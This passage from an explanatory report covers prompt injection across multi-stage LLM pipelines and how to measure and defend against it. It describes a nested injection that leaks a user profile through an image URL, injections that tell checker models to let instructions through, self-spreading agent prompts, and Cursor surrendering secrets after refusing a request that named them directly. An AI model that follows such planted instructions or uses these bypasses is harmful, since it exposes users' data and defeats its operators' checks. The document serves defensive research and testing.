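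The most serious demonstration stole a user's profile. Capitella assumed that the application would accept a request as part of a web address, so an attacker could put the whole nested input into a link and trick a user into clicking it. The application would run the chain with that user's profile in the prompts. An injected instruction would make the summary stage include an image whose address pointed to the attacker's server and contained an encoded copy of the profile. The user's browser would request that address to display the image, sending the profile to the attacker.

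In Capitella's test, the decoded text gave the name, age, height and weight of an invented user called John Doe, and a note that he was new to exercise. The encoded string contains one stray letter. GPT-4o presumably did the encoding itself, and an attacker could still read the data despite the error.

This theft depends on three conditions that have little to do with chaining: the profile has to be in the summary stage's prompt, the application has to display images from addresses that the model writes, and the attacker has to get a request into someone else's session. Removing any of these would stop the theft, even if the nested instructions reached the last stage. If the Workout Planner had no profiles, for example, the attacker could only change the summaries. The shop's reviewer wouldn't need anyone to click a link, but the shop's prompts contain nothing private to steal.

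The demonstration of the nested attack shows that one input can control stages that never receive it in its original form, and that a format meant to exclude text may fail to exclude it. Capitella gives no success rates, and the demonstration doesn't show how many versions of the input failed before one worked, or whether that version would work again.

GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Willison (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in a coding agent. Willison would love to believe that the problem is solved for people using those models in coding agents, but isn't convinced yet. The attacks in *BrowseSafe++* did far better against Sonnet 5 once the attacker could revise them and try again, which is a reason for caution. Neither test involved a fixed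 chain. A prompt that claims a fictional test mode in capital letters would probably work less well on a current model than it did on GPT-4o, but the chain would still lack a schema check.

### Recursive and second-order injection

The idea of attacking a second call through the first predates the Workout Planner. Schulhoff's *Recursive Injection* describes how to bypass a common defence in which one model checks another's output. In the example, the first model must say something positive about the user's text, and the second must answer YES or NO to whether the result contains anything offensive. The attacker's input makes the first model write an instruction to the second.

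A recursive injection is a nested attack with two stages, but its aim is narrower than that of Capitella's attack, which has to keep every stage producing useful output until the last one. The checking model only returns a verdict, so the attacker needs to change just one word of it for the first model's output to reach its destination. Schulhoff calls recursive injections difficult to carry out because the attacker has to think about how the developer built the check.

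*CommandSans* (2025) describes a related attack called "second-order prompt injection". Here GPT-4 reads an email before an agent does and tags any instructions in it for removal. The attacker's email contains one instruction for the agent and another telling GPT-4 to skip the first. GPT-4 returned the email with the instruction for the agent untouched. The two instructions can sit side by side, without nesting, because the tagging model's job is to return the email almost unchanged, so whatever it doesn't tag survives word for word. An attacker can't rely on this when a stage rewrites its input.

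### One instruction copied down the line

A nested payload needs one layer for each stage it is meant to control. An attacker can instead use text that tells each model to copy it onwards, as MASLEAK did with its form. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) compared the two approaches in simulated applications where a first agent read a web page, PDF or email, and other agents, such as a summariser and an editor, refined the result. The nested version had one layer, which told the first agent to output an instruction that the second agent would then receive.

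When each agent saw only its predecessors' messages, the nested version had trouble getting past two agents, while the copying version could go further. This is to be expected, since a single layer contains no instructions for a third agent. Lee and Tiwari didn't test deeper nesting. When every agent could read the full message history, the gap was much smaller on GPT-4o. For attacks that stole data, which required several agents to cooperate, the nested version slightly outperformed the copying version once there were more than three agents. The researchers suggest that the extra work of copying interfered with the attack.

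One layer is enough for a two-step chain. The copied text makes each agent abandon its role and repeat the same block. In a longer chain with strict formats, an agent that does this is unlikely to return the JSON that the next piece of software expects, a drawback these simulations don't show. Capitella's input is longer and more fragile, but it gives each stage something valid to produce.

More recent research suggests that the second hop is still a bottleneck. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, planted ideas in one of six coding agents and measured how far they spread. In one arrangement, that agent could message only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. Ideas that spread well when the first agent could reach everyone often failed here because the second agent didn't pass them on. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, and Claude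 Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 didn't take up the harmful idea that was tested on several models. The researchers call the threat "real but currently limited".

The attacker in their experiment controlled the first agent's system prompt, which is more control than the shop's reviewer has, who can only write a document. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that the same researchers searched old posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at this sort of spread but no successes.

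### Incidents in production systems

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. It uses "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and divides an attack into seven phases, from getting the text into a model's input to achieving the final goal. No attack in the review went through more than five phases. It is unclear how many went through at least four, because the review gives the number as at least 15 in one place and at least 21 in another, while its table by period adds up to 22.

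An attack can go through several of these phases in a single model call, so a high phase count doesn't mean the attack crossed several stages of a chain. The more relevant phase is lateral movement, in which an attack spreads from where it entered to other agents, users or applications. Eleven of the 36 attacks did this, none in 2023, three in 2024 and eight later. Of these, the review labels only the attack in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* "pipeline".

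| How the attack spread | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By using the application's permissions | 4 | A calendar invitation made Google Assistant open Zoom |
| By copying itself | 2 | Morris II, a worm that spread through email assistants |
| From agent to agent | 1 | Prompt Infection |
| From one application to another | 1 | A GitHub issue led an AI browser to leak Gmail data |
| Through the software supply chain | 1 | GitHub Copilot inserted a backdoor into a project |
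| Through code repositories | 1 | AgentHopper, a worm for coding assistants |
| Along a pipeline | 1 | AgentFlayer |

Brodt and colleagues cite AgentFlayer when they discuss pipelines in which one model's output becomes another's input, but Zenity Labs' own account of it describes a different setup. Many companies automatically copy customer emails from Zendesk, a support system, into Jira, which their programmers use to track tasks. An attacker can therefore create a Jira ticket by sending an email. If a programmer then asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to deal with the ticket, Cursor reads the attacker's text.

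Only one of the systems the text passes through is a model. Zendesk and Jira copy tickets without rewriting them, so the text is almost certain to survive and be parsed, and the only doubt is whether Cursor will follow it. Cursor refused to look for "API keys" but found a secret token when the ticket called such things "apples". In a further test, it located passwords for Amazon's cloud service. It didn't send them out by itself because the tester had switched off the setting that lets it act without approval. Cursor's developers described the problem as a known issue.

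Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports a case from June 2026 that follows the same pattern. Attackers put their text in fake bug reports, which reached programmers' AI assistants through Sentry, a service that records software errors. The security company Tenet says assistants at more than 100 organisations ran its harmless test code. Attacks on pipelines work in practice, but most recorded ones have passed through ordinary software, which is much easier to get through than a stage that rewrites all its input.

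The Google Assistant attack is the closest example of nesting in the review, although it has a different label. It used delayed invocation, in which one agent reads the attacker's text and writes a conditional instruction into the context of the orchestrator, the component that coordinates the other agents. After an ordinary event, such as the user saying thank you, a later model call carries out the instruction. In the demonstration, the assistant opened a Zoom meeting that streamed the victim's video. As in the Workout Planner, the attacker's text had to produce text that instructed a later call, but this attack took place in a conversation with shared history and no strict format between the calls.

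A case outside the review comes closer to one agent steering another. In 2025, AppOmni tested Now Assist, the AI system of the business software company ServiceNow. An injected instruction made an apparently harmless agent recruit more powerful ones, which could change or delete records and email their contents to outsiders. AppOmni also calls this second-order prompt injection, though nobody had to fool a checking model. Default settings let the agents find and recruit each other. Aaron Costello, who leads this research at AppOmni, told The Hacker News (2025) that this was the expected behaviour of those settings, not a bug in the AI. The shop's first call can't recruit other agents and can influence only the one that edits its draft.

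## Measuring where injected instructions survive

The final output alone can't show why an attack failed, as Capitella's two unsuccessful attacks on the Workout Planner illustrate. If the shop tested 100 reviews containing the BANANA instruction and the word never reached the website, the attack success rate would be 0%. But the first call might have ignored every instruction, or the second might have cut the word from every draft. If the second call was cutting the word, a change to the editing prompt could allow it to reach the website.

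*AgentWorm* (2026) tested text that spreads among AI agents by getting each one to save it in a configuration file, run a command and pass the text on. An attack counted as successful only if all three happened. Restricting the agents' ability to run commands lowered the success rate from 65% to 0%. However, the agents still saved the text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, almost as often as before, so an attack that didn't need a command would have kept working.

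### Canary tokens

To find where an attack stopped, a tester can plant a canary token (a unique string) in the attacker's text and search for it in everything that each stage reads and writes. The attack got at least as far as the last place where the string appears. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) builds each canary from a fixed word, a label and six random characters, so an accidental match is very unlikely. BANANA is a weaker canary because an ordinary word is more likely to appear by chance. The paper's software scans nine output channels and records the session in which each canary first appears.

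Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, used canaries to follow injected instructions from one agent to another. (A kill chain, in security, is the series of steps that an attack has to complete.) In the two-agent relay, the first agent reads a document and writes a summary to a shared memory. The second agent reads the memory and sends a report. Wang defines four stages, which fit the shop fairly well:

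| Stage | Where the canary appears | Equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | In the text that the first agent reads | The review, inside the first prompt |
| Persisted | In what the first agent writes to memory | The draft, y1 |
| Relayed | In what the second agent reads from memory | The draft, inside the second prompt |
| Executed | In the report that the second agent sends | The published reply, y2 |

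In the shop, a canary that persists is always relayed too, since the code copies the draft into the second prompt unchanged.

### What the canaries showed

Wang ran 950 trials on five models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, a DeepSeek model, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. The canary reached the model in all 428 trials that used text attacks with no defence, so the differences between models arose later. In the relay, the instruction survived summarising in 8 of 8 runs for GPT-4o-mini, 8 of 8 for DeepSeek, 3 of 20 for GPT-5-mini and 0 of 40 for the two Claude models combined.

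A smaller set of runs hid the instruction in PDF files. These are the results when the attacker's text came at the end of the document and the same model played both agents:

| Model | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

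Three of the four models have a success rate of 0%, for three different reasons. Claude Haiku left the instruction out of its summary. GPT-4o-mini passed the instruction on, but the second agent didn't act on it. GPT-5-mini never opened the PDF, so its result is evidence of a broken test and doesn't measure security.

How the injected text reached the model mattered as much as which model it was. DeepSeek followed none of the 24 attacks that came through the agent's memory but all 8 that came in a tool's output. GPT-4o-mini followed 53% of attacks overall but all 12 that came through memory. An average over several routes therefore depends heavily on how many attacks used each one. Attacks that tried to gain extra permissions worked in only 2 of 132 runs across the models, which Wang attributes to a badly designed payload.

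Wang also paired different models, with three runs per pair. When Claude Haiku wrote the summary, no canary reached GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-4o-mini wrote it, Haiku acted on the instruction in 2 of 3 runs. Haiku thus seemed to filter out the instruction when writing a summary but act on it when reading GPT-4o-mini's, which would be trust inheritance in the model's behaviour. GPT-4o-mini acted on the instruction in all three of DeepSeek's summaries but in none of its own three. Wang guesses that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it into something less like a command. If so, a canary in the shop's draft wouldn't show whether the second call would obey the text around it.

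### Defences on the wrong channel

The study tested four defences: a filter on what agents write to memory, a detector for malicious requests, spotlighting (marking outside text so the model can recognise it as data), and a combination. The detector examined the queries agents sent to tools, but the PDF attacks arrived in the text a tool returned, so the detector made no difference. DeepSeek still followed every attack placed at the end of a PDF, and GPT-4o-mini still followed a third of the attacks in invisible white text.

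The memory filter stopped all 12 of the PDF attacks that Wang reports for it, because those attacks had to pass through memory. It presumably can't stop an attack when the agent acts directly on a tool's output. The March 2026 abstract of *Kill-Chain Canaries* reports a 100% attack success rate against all four defences, including this filter, which the PDF results contradict. The revised abstract, from April, says only that each defence failed on at least one channel. It also reports 950 runs, up from 764, apparently because it includes the PDF and audio tests. The main results for the models are unchanged.

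Spotlighting helps in some settings. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found in *METAPI* that it cut attack success from 50.0% to 25.0% on personal-assistant tasks, but only from 44.4% to 37.8% on command-line tasks.

A filter on the shop's draft would check all the outside text that the second call reads. If the developer later re-grounded the second call in the original review, that review would reach the call without passing through the filter, and the old test results would no longer apply.

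### Weak points in the evidence

Wang is the sole author. Every scenario used the same task of summarising a document and sending a report. The payloads were undisguised instructions, which a model can recognise more easily than disguised ones. With three runs per pair of models, Haiku's result of 2 of 3 is consistent with a true rate from 21% to 94%. Wang treats these results as hypotheses. The counts in the main results table add up to 412 attacks, not 428.

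A less obvious problem is that Wang set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. Setting it to 0 removes most of the variation, so 20 runs on the same input are closer to one observation than to 20.

The models are also well behind current ones, and newer models from the same companies are still vulnerable. In *METAPI*, attacks that another model had refined succeeded more than 20% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In *BrowseSafe++*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was also among the agents that did far worse once the attacker could revise the injections. Although the 0 of 40 for Claude is good evidence about one fixed payload, it is weak evidence about an attacker who can change it.

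### Ten tries at 15%

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

GPT-5-mini let the instruction through in 3 of 20 runs, or 15%. At that rate, a summarising step would let through at least one of ten attacks about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80).

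That figure is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 20 runs is about 5% to 36%, so the chance of at least one success in ten tries could be anywhere from 40% to 99%. Zero successes don't prove safety, because after n independent runs without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, again with 95% confidence. For Claude's 0 of 40, that upper limit is about 7%, and at that rate ten tries would produce at least one success about half the time.

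The larger problem is that tries often aren't independent, as is also true of attempts to extract a prompt. Suppose half of all attack reviews work 30% of the time and the other half never work, perhaps because the first call handles some products differently. The average success rate is still 15%, but an attacker who picks one review and submits it ten times has only a 49% chance of succeeding at least once, because half the reviews can't work. If 15% of reviews always worked and the rest never did, ten tries would be no better than one. Whenever the success rate varies between reviews, putting the average into the formula overstates an attacker's chance of succeeding by resending the same review.

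Repeated attempts help an attacker less than the average success rate suggests. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on 13 tasks with spotlighting, and the best type of attack succeeded 44% of the time. Ten independent tries at that rate would almost always produce a success, but the chance calculated from each task's own rate was only 60%, because some tasks were easy to attack and others nearly impossible. In *AgentWorm*, allowing up to three attempts raised the success rate against the model GLM-5 from 48% to 56%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to 86%.

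Attackers who learn between tries have a better chance on later tries than on their first. In the email contest *LLMail-Inject*, teams that eventually beat a defence first failed an average of 89 times against text classifiers and 506 times against an LLM judge. They could change their emails after each failure, so these averages don't measure the success rate of any one email. The shop could limit such learning by blocking an account after the first strange review.

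### Survival through rewriting

*Prompt Infection*, the 2024 simulation of text that copies itself from agent to agent, was an early attempt to find out why such attacks fail. Lee and Tiwari sorted the failures by cause. Ignoring the attack apparently accounted for 66% of the failures with GPT-4o and 9% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 more often copied the text incompletely, or applied the user's request to it, for instance by summarising the instruction instead of obeying it. The shop wants its second call to treat injected text in this last way. Lee and Tiwari also found that a compromised GPT-4o carried out the attacker's tasks more accurately, so they warned against assuming that a stronger model is safer.

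Rewriting weakens injected instructions. When agents in *AgentWorm* had to rewrite the malicious text themselves, 74% of attempts to infect the next agent succeeded, compared with 96% when they recommended a file that contained it. The text lost some of its authority with each rewrite, as when a coordinator's directive became a suggestion from a peer. *SynChain* (2026) models the combined loss over several steps as an exponential fall in success, which it offers as an approximation rather than a prediction. In its tests on agents that operate a computer, one-step attacks worked about 98% of the time, but success collapsed after three steps.

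*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured survival on newer models. Each simulated user had a personal assistant with a memory. The assistants never communicated directly, so the attack could spread only when one assistant wrote it into a document that another later read. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the attacker's goal reached a first assistant in 80% of runs, a second step in 57%, a third in 40% and a fourth in 24%. Most of the loss occurred when assistants wrote documents. They usually adopted the goal after reading an infected document, but they included it in only 69% of the documents they wrote, and the exact instruction in 55%. Both of these writing rates were about half as high for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6.

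These figures are too high for a chain like the shop's, because the attacker also ran a server that put a clean copy of the attack back into each document. But the gap between 69% and 55% matters for any test because it shows that an attack's goal can survive a change in wording. An exact string search would miss paraphrases, so the researchers had a model judge each document and include them in the count.

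An attack can also succeed without leaving any marker. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) had models summarise computer security logs containing planted text, including a forged closing tag and a verdict that the activity was harmless. With only basic defences, the summaries never repeated the verdict, but in 96% of cases they left out the real attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A canary test would have recorded none of these as successes. In the shop example, the equivalent would be a review that makes the reply omit another point in the text, such as a safety complaint.

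The position of the planted text also matters. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), instructions at the beginning of a document got into an agent's memory 73.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% for instructions at the end. The invisible white text in Wang's PDFs may have had the same advantage, because the software extracted it before the rest of the page.

Finally, some instructions appear in summaries without an attacker. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied the notes that agents write for themselves when their context fills up. On new tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries contained restrictions that nobody had imposed, and 0.1% claimed permissions that nobody had granted. For another model, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. Researchers who don't compare their results with runs without an injection could mistake these errors for the effects of an attack.

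### A test procedure for the shop

Unlike an attacker, the shop's developer can see every intermediate output and start the chain at any point. A thorough test would use both advantages.

1. **Log everything.** Save the review, both completed prompts, the draft, the reply and the published text for every run. Use the live application's model and temperature. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise repeats each request 100 times at its software's default temperature, because a test with the randomness removed doesn't show what happens when someone asks again.
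2. **Choose the markers.** A random string is easy to trace, but an editing model is more likely to cut it than an ordinary word. The shop could use a different fruit in each run and check that the rest of the review doesn't mention it. If the second call translated replies into German, the search would have to include "Banane".
3. **Run clean reviews.** Use the same reviews without the instruction, and a few that mention the fruit innocently. These show how often the marker appears without an attack.
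4. **Attack the whole chain.** Write 20 different attack reviews and run each 20 times. Count the marker in the drafts and in the replies, and keep separate totals for each review, so that clustering is visible.
5. **Attack the second call directly.** Give it prepared drafts that contain the marker as a stray word, as a word to quote to the support team, and as part of an instruction to the editor. *Simulating Model-to-Model Prompt Injection in LLM-Powered Security Pipelines* describes a small test program that inserts text between stages in this way. The step is necessary even if no marker reached a draft in step 4, because Claude Haiku blocked the instruction as a writer and then followed it as a reader.
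6. **Find the cause.** Take a draft that led to a marked reply, replace the suspect sentence with neutral text of similar length, and run the second call again several times. As a control, replace a different sentence instead. Chu used this method to test which sentences in a summary changed an agent's behaviour. In a re-grounded chain, a marker that still appears must have come from the review.
7. **Read a sample.** Look for missing complaints and for replies that name the marker only to refuse it, which a string search would count as successes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) checks each answer by hand for two things, whether the model followed the planted instruction and whether it pointed the instruction out.

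The developer should repeat the test after any change to the model or either template. Suppose that 120 of the 400 drafts in step 4 contain the marker, but only six replies do. The overall success rate is only 1.5% because the edit removes 95% of the markers, but the first call still lets through 30% of attacks. If a higher word limit led the edit to remove only half of the markers, the overall rate would rise to 15%, even with the first prompt unchanged.

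## Using a second prompt as a check

In the invented test results above, the shop's second call removed 95% of the markers, although its prompt was written only to produce a short, warm reply. A developer could write a second prompt specifically to stop attacks. How well this check works depends largely on what text the checking model reads and whether the attacker has prepared for the check.

### Detecting, cleaning and correcting

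A detecting prompt receives a text and returns a verdict:

v = M(p_detect, x)

Ordinary code then reads v and blocks the review, sends it to a person or lets it through. The review itself stays as it was. A cleaning prompt receives the same review and returns a new version, x′, without the planted instruction. The rest of the chain uses the new version:

x′ = M(p_clean, x)

y1 = M(p1, x′)

A correcting prompt instructs the model to improve the draft, as the shop's p2 already does. This is weak protection because a draft that tells customers to quote BANANA to the support team may have none of the faults listed in the prompt.

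A detector can run at the start or end of a chain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes input checks, which inspect outside material before an agent reads it, from output checks, which inspect the proposed response for leaks, broken rules and departures from the operator's request. In the shop example, an input check would receive the BANANA instruction in the attacker's own words. An output check would receive only a polite sentence about a kettle, which looks less like an attack, but the check could catch a bad reply whatever its cause.

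Cleaning is harder than detecting because the model has to work out where the planted text starts and stops. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a module called CheckTool that narrows the search by showing the text to a model and checking whether the model tries to use a tool. If it does, another model call receives the text and the tool's name and has to remove whatever caused the attempt. Otherwise, CheckTool treats the text as safe. An instruction to write BANANA would therefore pass, because writing a word doesn't require a tool.

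*SPILLWAY* (2026) cleans with fixed rules instead of a model, so an attacker has no model to persuade during cleaning. The rules remove or replace forged role markers, sentences that address the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. One rule targets the benchmark's exact injection template, so it presumably helps only on that benchmark.

### Willison's argument against more AI

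Five days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, rejected the idea of using language models to guard language models. A checking model has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can include instructions for the checker too. Willison's favourite example, by Marco Bueno, contains one instruction for the model doing the task and another telling the injection detector to report that nothing happened. The email in *CommandSans* used the same structure, telling GPT-4 not to tag an instruction for removal.

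Filters also block innocent text. In the 2000s, websites often blocked malicious scripts in comments by deleting anything that looked like an HTML tag, which made it impossible to discuss HTML there. Similarly, a translation service with an injection filter couldn't translate Willison's own post, because the post quotes injections.

Willison's main objection is that a filter which works 99% of the time is no good in security, because attackers will look for the other 1% and can copy each other's successes. Developers can be certain that a fix for SQL injection works, but they cannot be certain of a fix that relies on another model.

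Willison accepted that a filter might be enough for an application that needs only a restricted kind of language, and that 95% might be good enough for some applications. But Willison also wrote that anyone building software that takes untrusted input and tweets the response should think twice. The shop's application comes close to that description.

### The case for imperfect layers

People who build layered defences agree with much of this. In an October 2025 post, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described the "overlapping guardrails" around the company's new browser agent and called prompt injection an unsolved problem. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's aim as making attacks difficult and costly, a more modest goal than making them impossible.

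Suppose that 10% of attack reviews get BANANA onto the shop's website, and the developer adds a detector that misses 20% of attacks. If the detector's misses are independent of whether the first call obeys the attack, the success rate falls to 2%, and the chance of at least one success in ten tries falls from 65% to 18%. The benefit is smaller if the reviews that fool the detector are also the ones that the first call obeys, which is plausible when the same model does both jobs. Adding detectors also increases false alarms. Two independent detectors that each flag 5% of innocent reviews will together flag almost 10%.

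In the blog series *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) replied to Stuckey that defence in depth could create a false sense of security, because someone will get through if attacks are harder but still possible. Willison did like OpenAI's plan to spot and block new attack campaigns quickly, which a company can do when it monitors all its users' traffic.

The disagreement is partly about how much harm one successful attack does. If an agent can transfer money, a 2% success rate is unacceptable. The shop can delete a silly reply, so a detector that cuts the number of silly replies by four fifths would be useful to its staff. The detector would be much less useful if the attacker could plant a fraudulent link that customers click before anyone notices.

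### A pipeline that stopped every attack

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result for checking agents in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. They wrote 55 attacks in eight categories, including direct orders to ignore the system prompt, disguised commands and requests to delegate work to another agent. They tested the attacks on two old models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, in a plain question-answering application.

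One of their designs, the chain, resembles a draft followed by a second prompt. A model writes an answer, and a guard agent checks it for broken rules, signs of an attack and the wrong format before the user sees it. In the coordinator design, an agent classifies the user's message first. If the message looks like an attack, the agent returns a fixed refusal and the main model never receives the message. The researchers also tested a simple filter that matched predefined patterns and used no agents.

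| Defence | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Coordinator | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Chain with guard | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The 400 attack instances the study reports include 200 undefended runs. The attack failed in 145 of those runs, and direct orders to ignore instructions never worked. The guard in the chain therefore had only about 15 attacks to stop.

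The pattern filter scored perfectly, but Hossain and colleagues took its patterns from the same set of attacks that they used to test it, so it was bound to do well. Because no checker could beat a perfect score, the test can't show any advantage in using a model as the checker. The researchers report that the defences preserved normal service for harmless questions but give no false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a defence blocks.

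The evaluation also used fixed attacks that nobody revised after seeing the defence, and Hossain and colleagues list adaptive attackers among the open problems. This is a serious gap, because Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attackers who adapt to a defence can usually beat it, even when its developers had reported stopping almost every attack. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one limited part of a broader defence.

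*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the kind of check matters. The experiment used an LLM-driven attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets, learning from each response over hundreds of rounds. Across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

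That filter's task was easier than the shop's would be, since code can search for a secret the developer knows. The shop could block the word BANANA the same way, but it doesn't know which words a real attacker will choose.

### False alarms on current models

*BrowseSafe++* provides the best figures on current models as detectors. Its researchers collected injections mostly from real websites and paired each attacked page with a clean copy of the same page. A detector therefore couldn't score well just by learning which sites looked suspicious. They asked 16 models to classify 18,350 pages, half of them attacked. These are some of the results for pages in HTML, with the last column calculated from the study's other scores:

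| Detector | Clean pages flagged | Attacks caught, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.32% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.32% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.03% | 80% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.35% | 98% |

The general-purpose models either flag many clean pages or miss many attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard, a very small model trained only for this task, seems to avoid both problems. However, it had an advantage because it was trained on other pages from the same collection, and its developers include staff of Perplexity, which makes a browser agent. On the same pages in Markdown, its false-positive rate was 7.40%.

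These rates look worse when attacks are rare. If one review in 1,000 contained an attack, a detector with GPT-6 Astra's rates would flag about 144 reviews to catch it. One with Opus 5.5's rates would flag about 41 and miss one attack in five. The shop could tolerate 41 flags if each only meant that someone read the reply before it went online, but not if 40 honest customers got no answer. The shop's false-alarm rate would probably be lower, because the rates above come from web pages, which are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels, that can confuse a detector.

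Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. It flagged 6.53% of the clean pages it answered, or 23.57% of all clean pages if refusals count as flags. A developer therefore has to decide what the code should do when the checker returns no verdict.

One result supports using a separate check. *BrowseSafe++* also had 15 of the models carry out tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page in the detection test. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5. Evidently, a model can detect an attack when asked to look for one and still follow it while doing a task. But these injections targeted the agent doing the task. An attacker who knew about the separate check could write an injection that targets both, as Bueno did.

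*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) provides data on Willison's complaint about innocent text. It tested seven detectors, mostly small classifiers, on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. But the same detector blocked about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections.

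Changing the detectors' sensitivity didn't solve this. For the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained, no threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts. Training on harmless lookalikes almost eliminated false alarms on prompts of the same kind, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the figure of a third isn't an estimate for everyday use. Few kettle reviews discuss computer security, so false alarms are less of a concern for the shop than for a programmers' forum.

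Long documents cause more extreme failures. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine existing detectors against one type of attack on tasks such as reviewing a paper. On the paper-review task, three detectors flagged every clean document and two missed every attack. A developer who tested the first three only on documents containing attacks would have thought they were perfect.

### Cleaning that removes too much

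Cleaning lets the rest of a harmless text through, which seems less disruptive than blocking it, but it may also remove something the next call needs.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a test around this danger in *No More, No Less*. They took 89 tasks for agents that use a computer's command line, removed a necessary detail from each request, and put it in a file that the agent would probably read. Next to the detail they put an irrelevant instruction, such as one to save the system's version number. A good agent would use the detail and ignore the instruction.

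Without a defence, an agent running GPT-5.4 mini carried out the irrelevant instruction 65% of the time and completed 36% of the tasks. With SIC, a defence in which a model rewrites instructions found in outside text, the agent carried out the irrelevant instruction 3% of the time but completed only 1% of the tasks, because the rewriting removed the useful detail along with the distraction.

The other five defences also reduced unwanted actions, but usually reduced task completion too. Task Shield, which uses a model to check whether each instruction serves the user's goal, did much better than SIC on GPT-5.4 mini, with 7% unwanted actions and 33% of tasks completed. This result did not hold for the other two models that Mavali and colleagues tested. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) made a wider comparison and similarly found that no defence it tested was highly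 trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

The files in these tasks are hard to clean because each task depends on text that reads like an instruction. Most reviews contain nothing that the shop's model has to follow. But a customer might write "please tell me how to order a new lid", and a strict cleaner could delete the request that the reply should answer.

### A checker that never reads the web page

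Bueno's trick works only if the attacker's words reach the checker. Google has built a checker that avoids this for the agent in its Chrome browser, partly inspired by the Dual LLM pattern, which separates a trusted model from one that reads outside text. One model, the planner, reads web pages and proposes the next action, such as clicking a button. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then approves or rejects the action:

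v = M(p_critic, g, a)

Here g is the user's goal and a is metadata about the proposed action. The web page doesn't appear in the line, so the critic never receives the page's text. Suppose a user asks for a T-shirt and a malicious page causes the planner to propose sending an email instead. The critic can detect that the email is unrelated to buying a T-shirt. If it rejects the action, the planner receives feedback and tries again, or returns control to the user after repeated failures.

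Parker says the critic sees no "unfiltered untrustworthy web content", so a page can't poison it directly. An indirect route may remain, because the planner has read the page and its proposal determines a. Parker doesn't list the metadata fields, but if they included, for example, text that the agent was about to type, a compromised planner could put a message to the critic there. The critic could also miss an attack that stays close to the user's goal, such as one that makes the agent buy a more expensive T-shirt.

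Google also uses a separate classifier that reads every page the agent sees, and the agent is meant to ask the user before purchases and other important steps. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the critic the same way. Neither account includes figures for how many attacks the critic stops or how many legitimate actions it rejects, so the argument for using it is based on its design.

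The shop can't copy this arrangement directly, because its only action is to publish text, and a checker has to read the text to judge it. Code could extract a few facts from each reply, such as whether it contains a web address or a word in capitals, and show the checker only those. The checker would then notice BANANA but miss a false promise of a refund written in ordinary words.

### Flaws that revision adds

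Correction can do harm even when nobody is attacking. The clearest evidence comes from programming, where tools can count security flaws after each revision.

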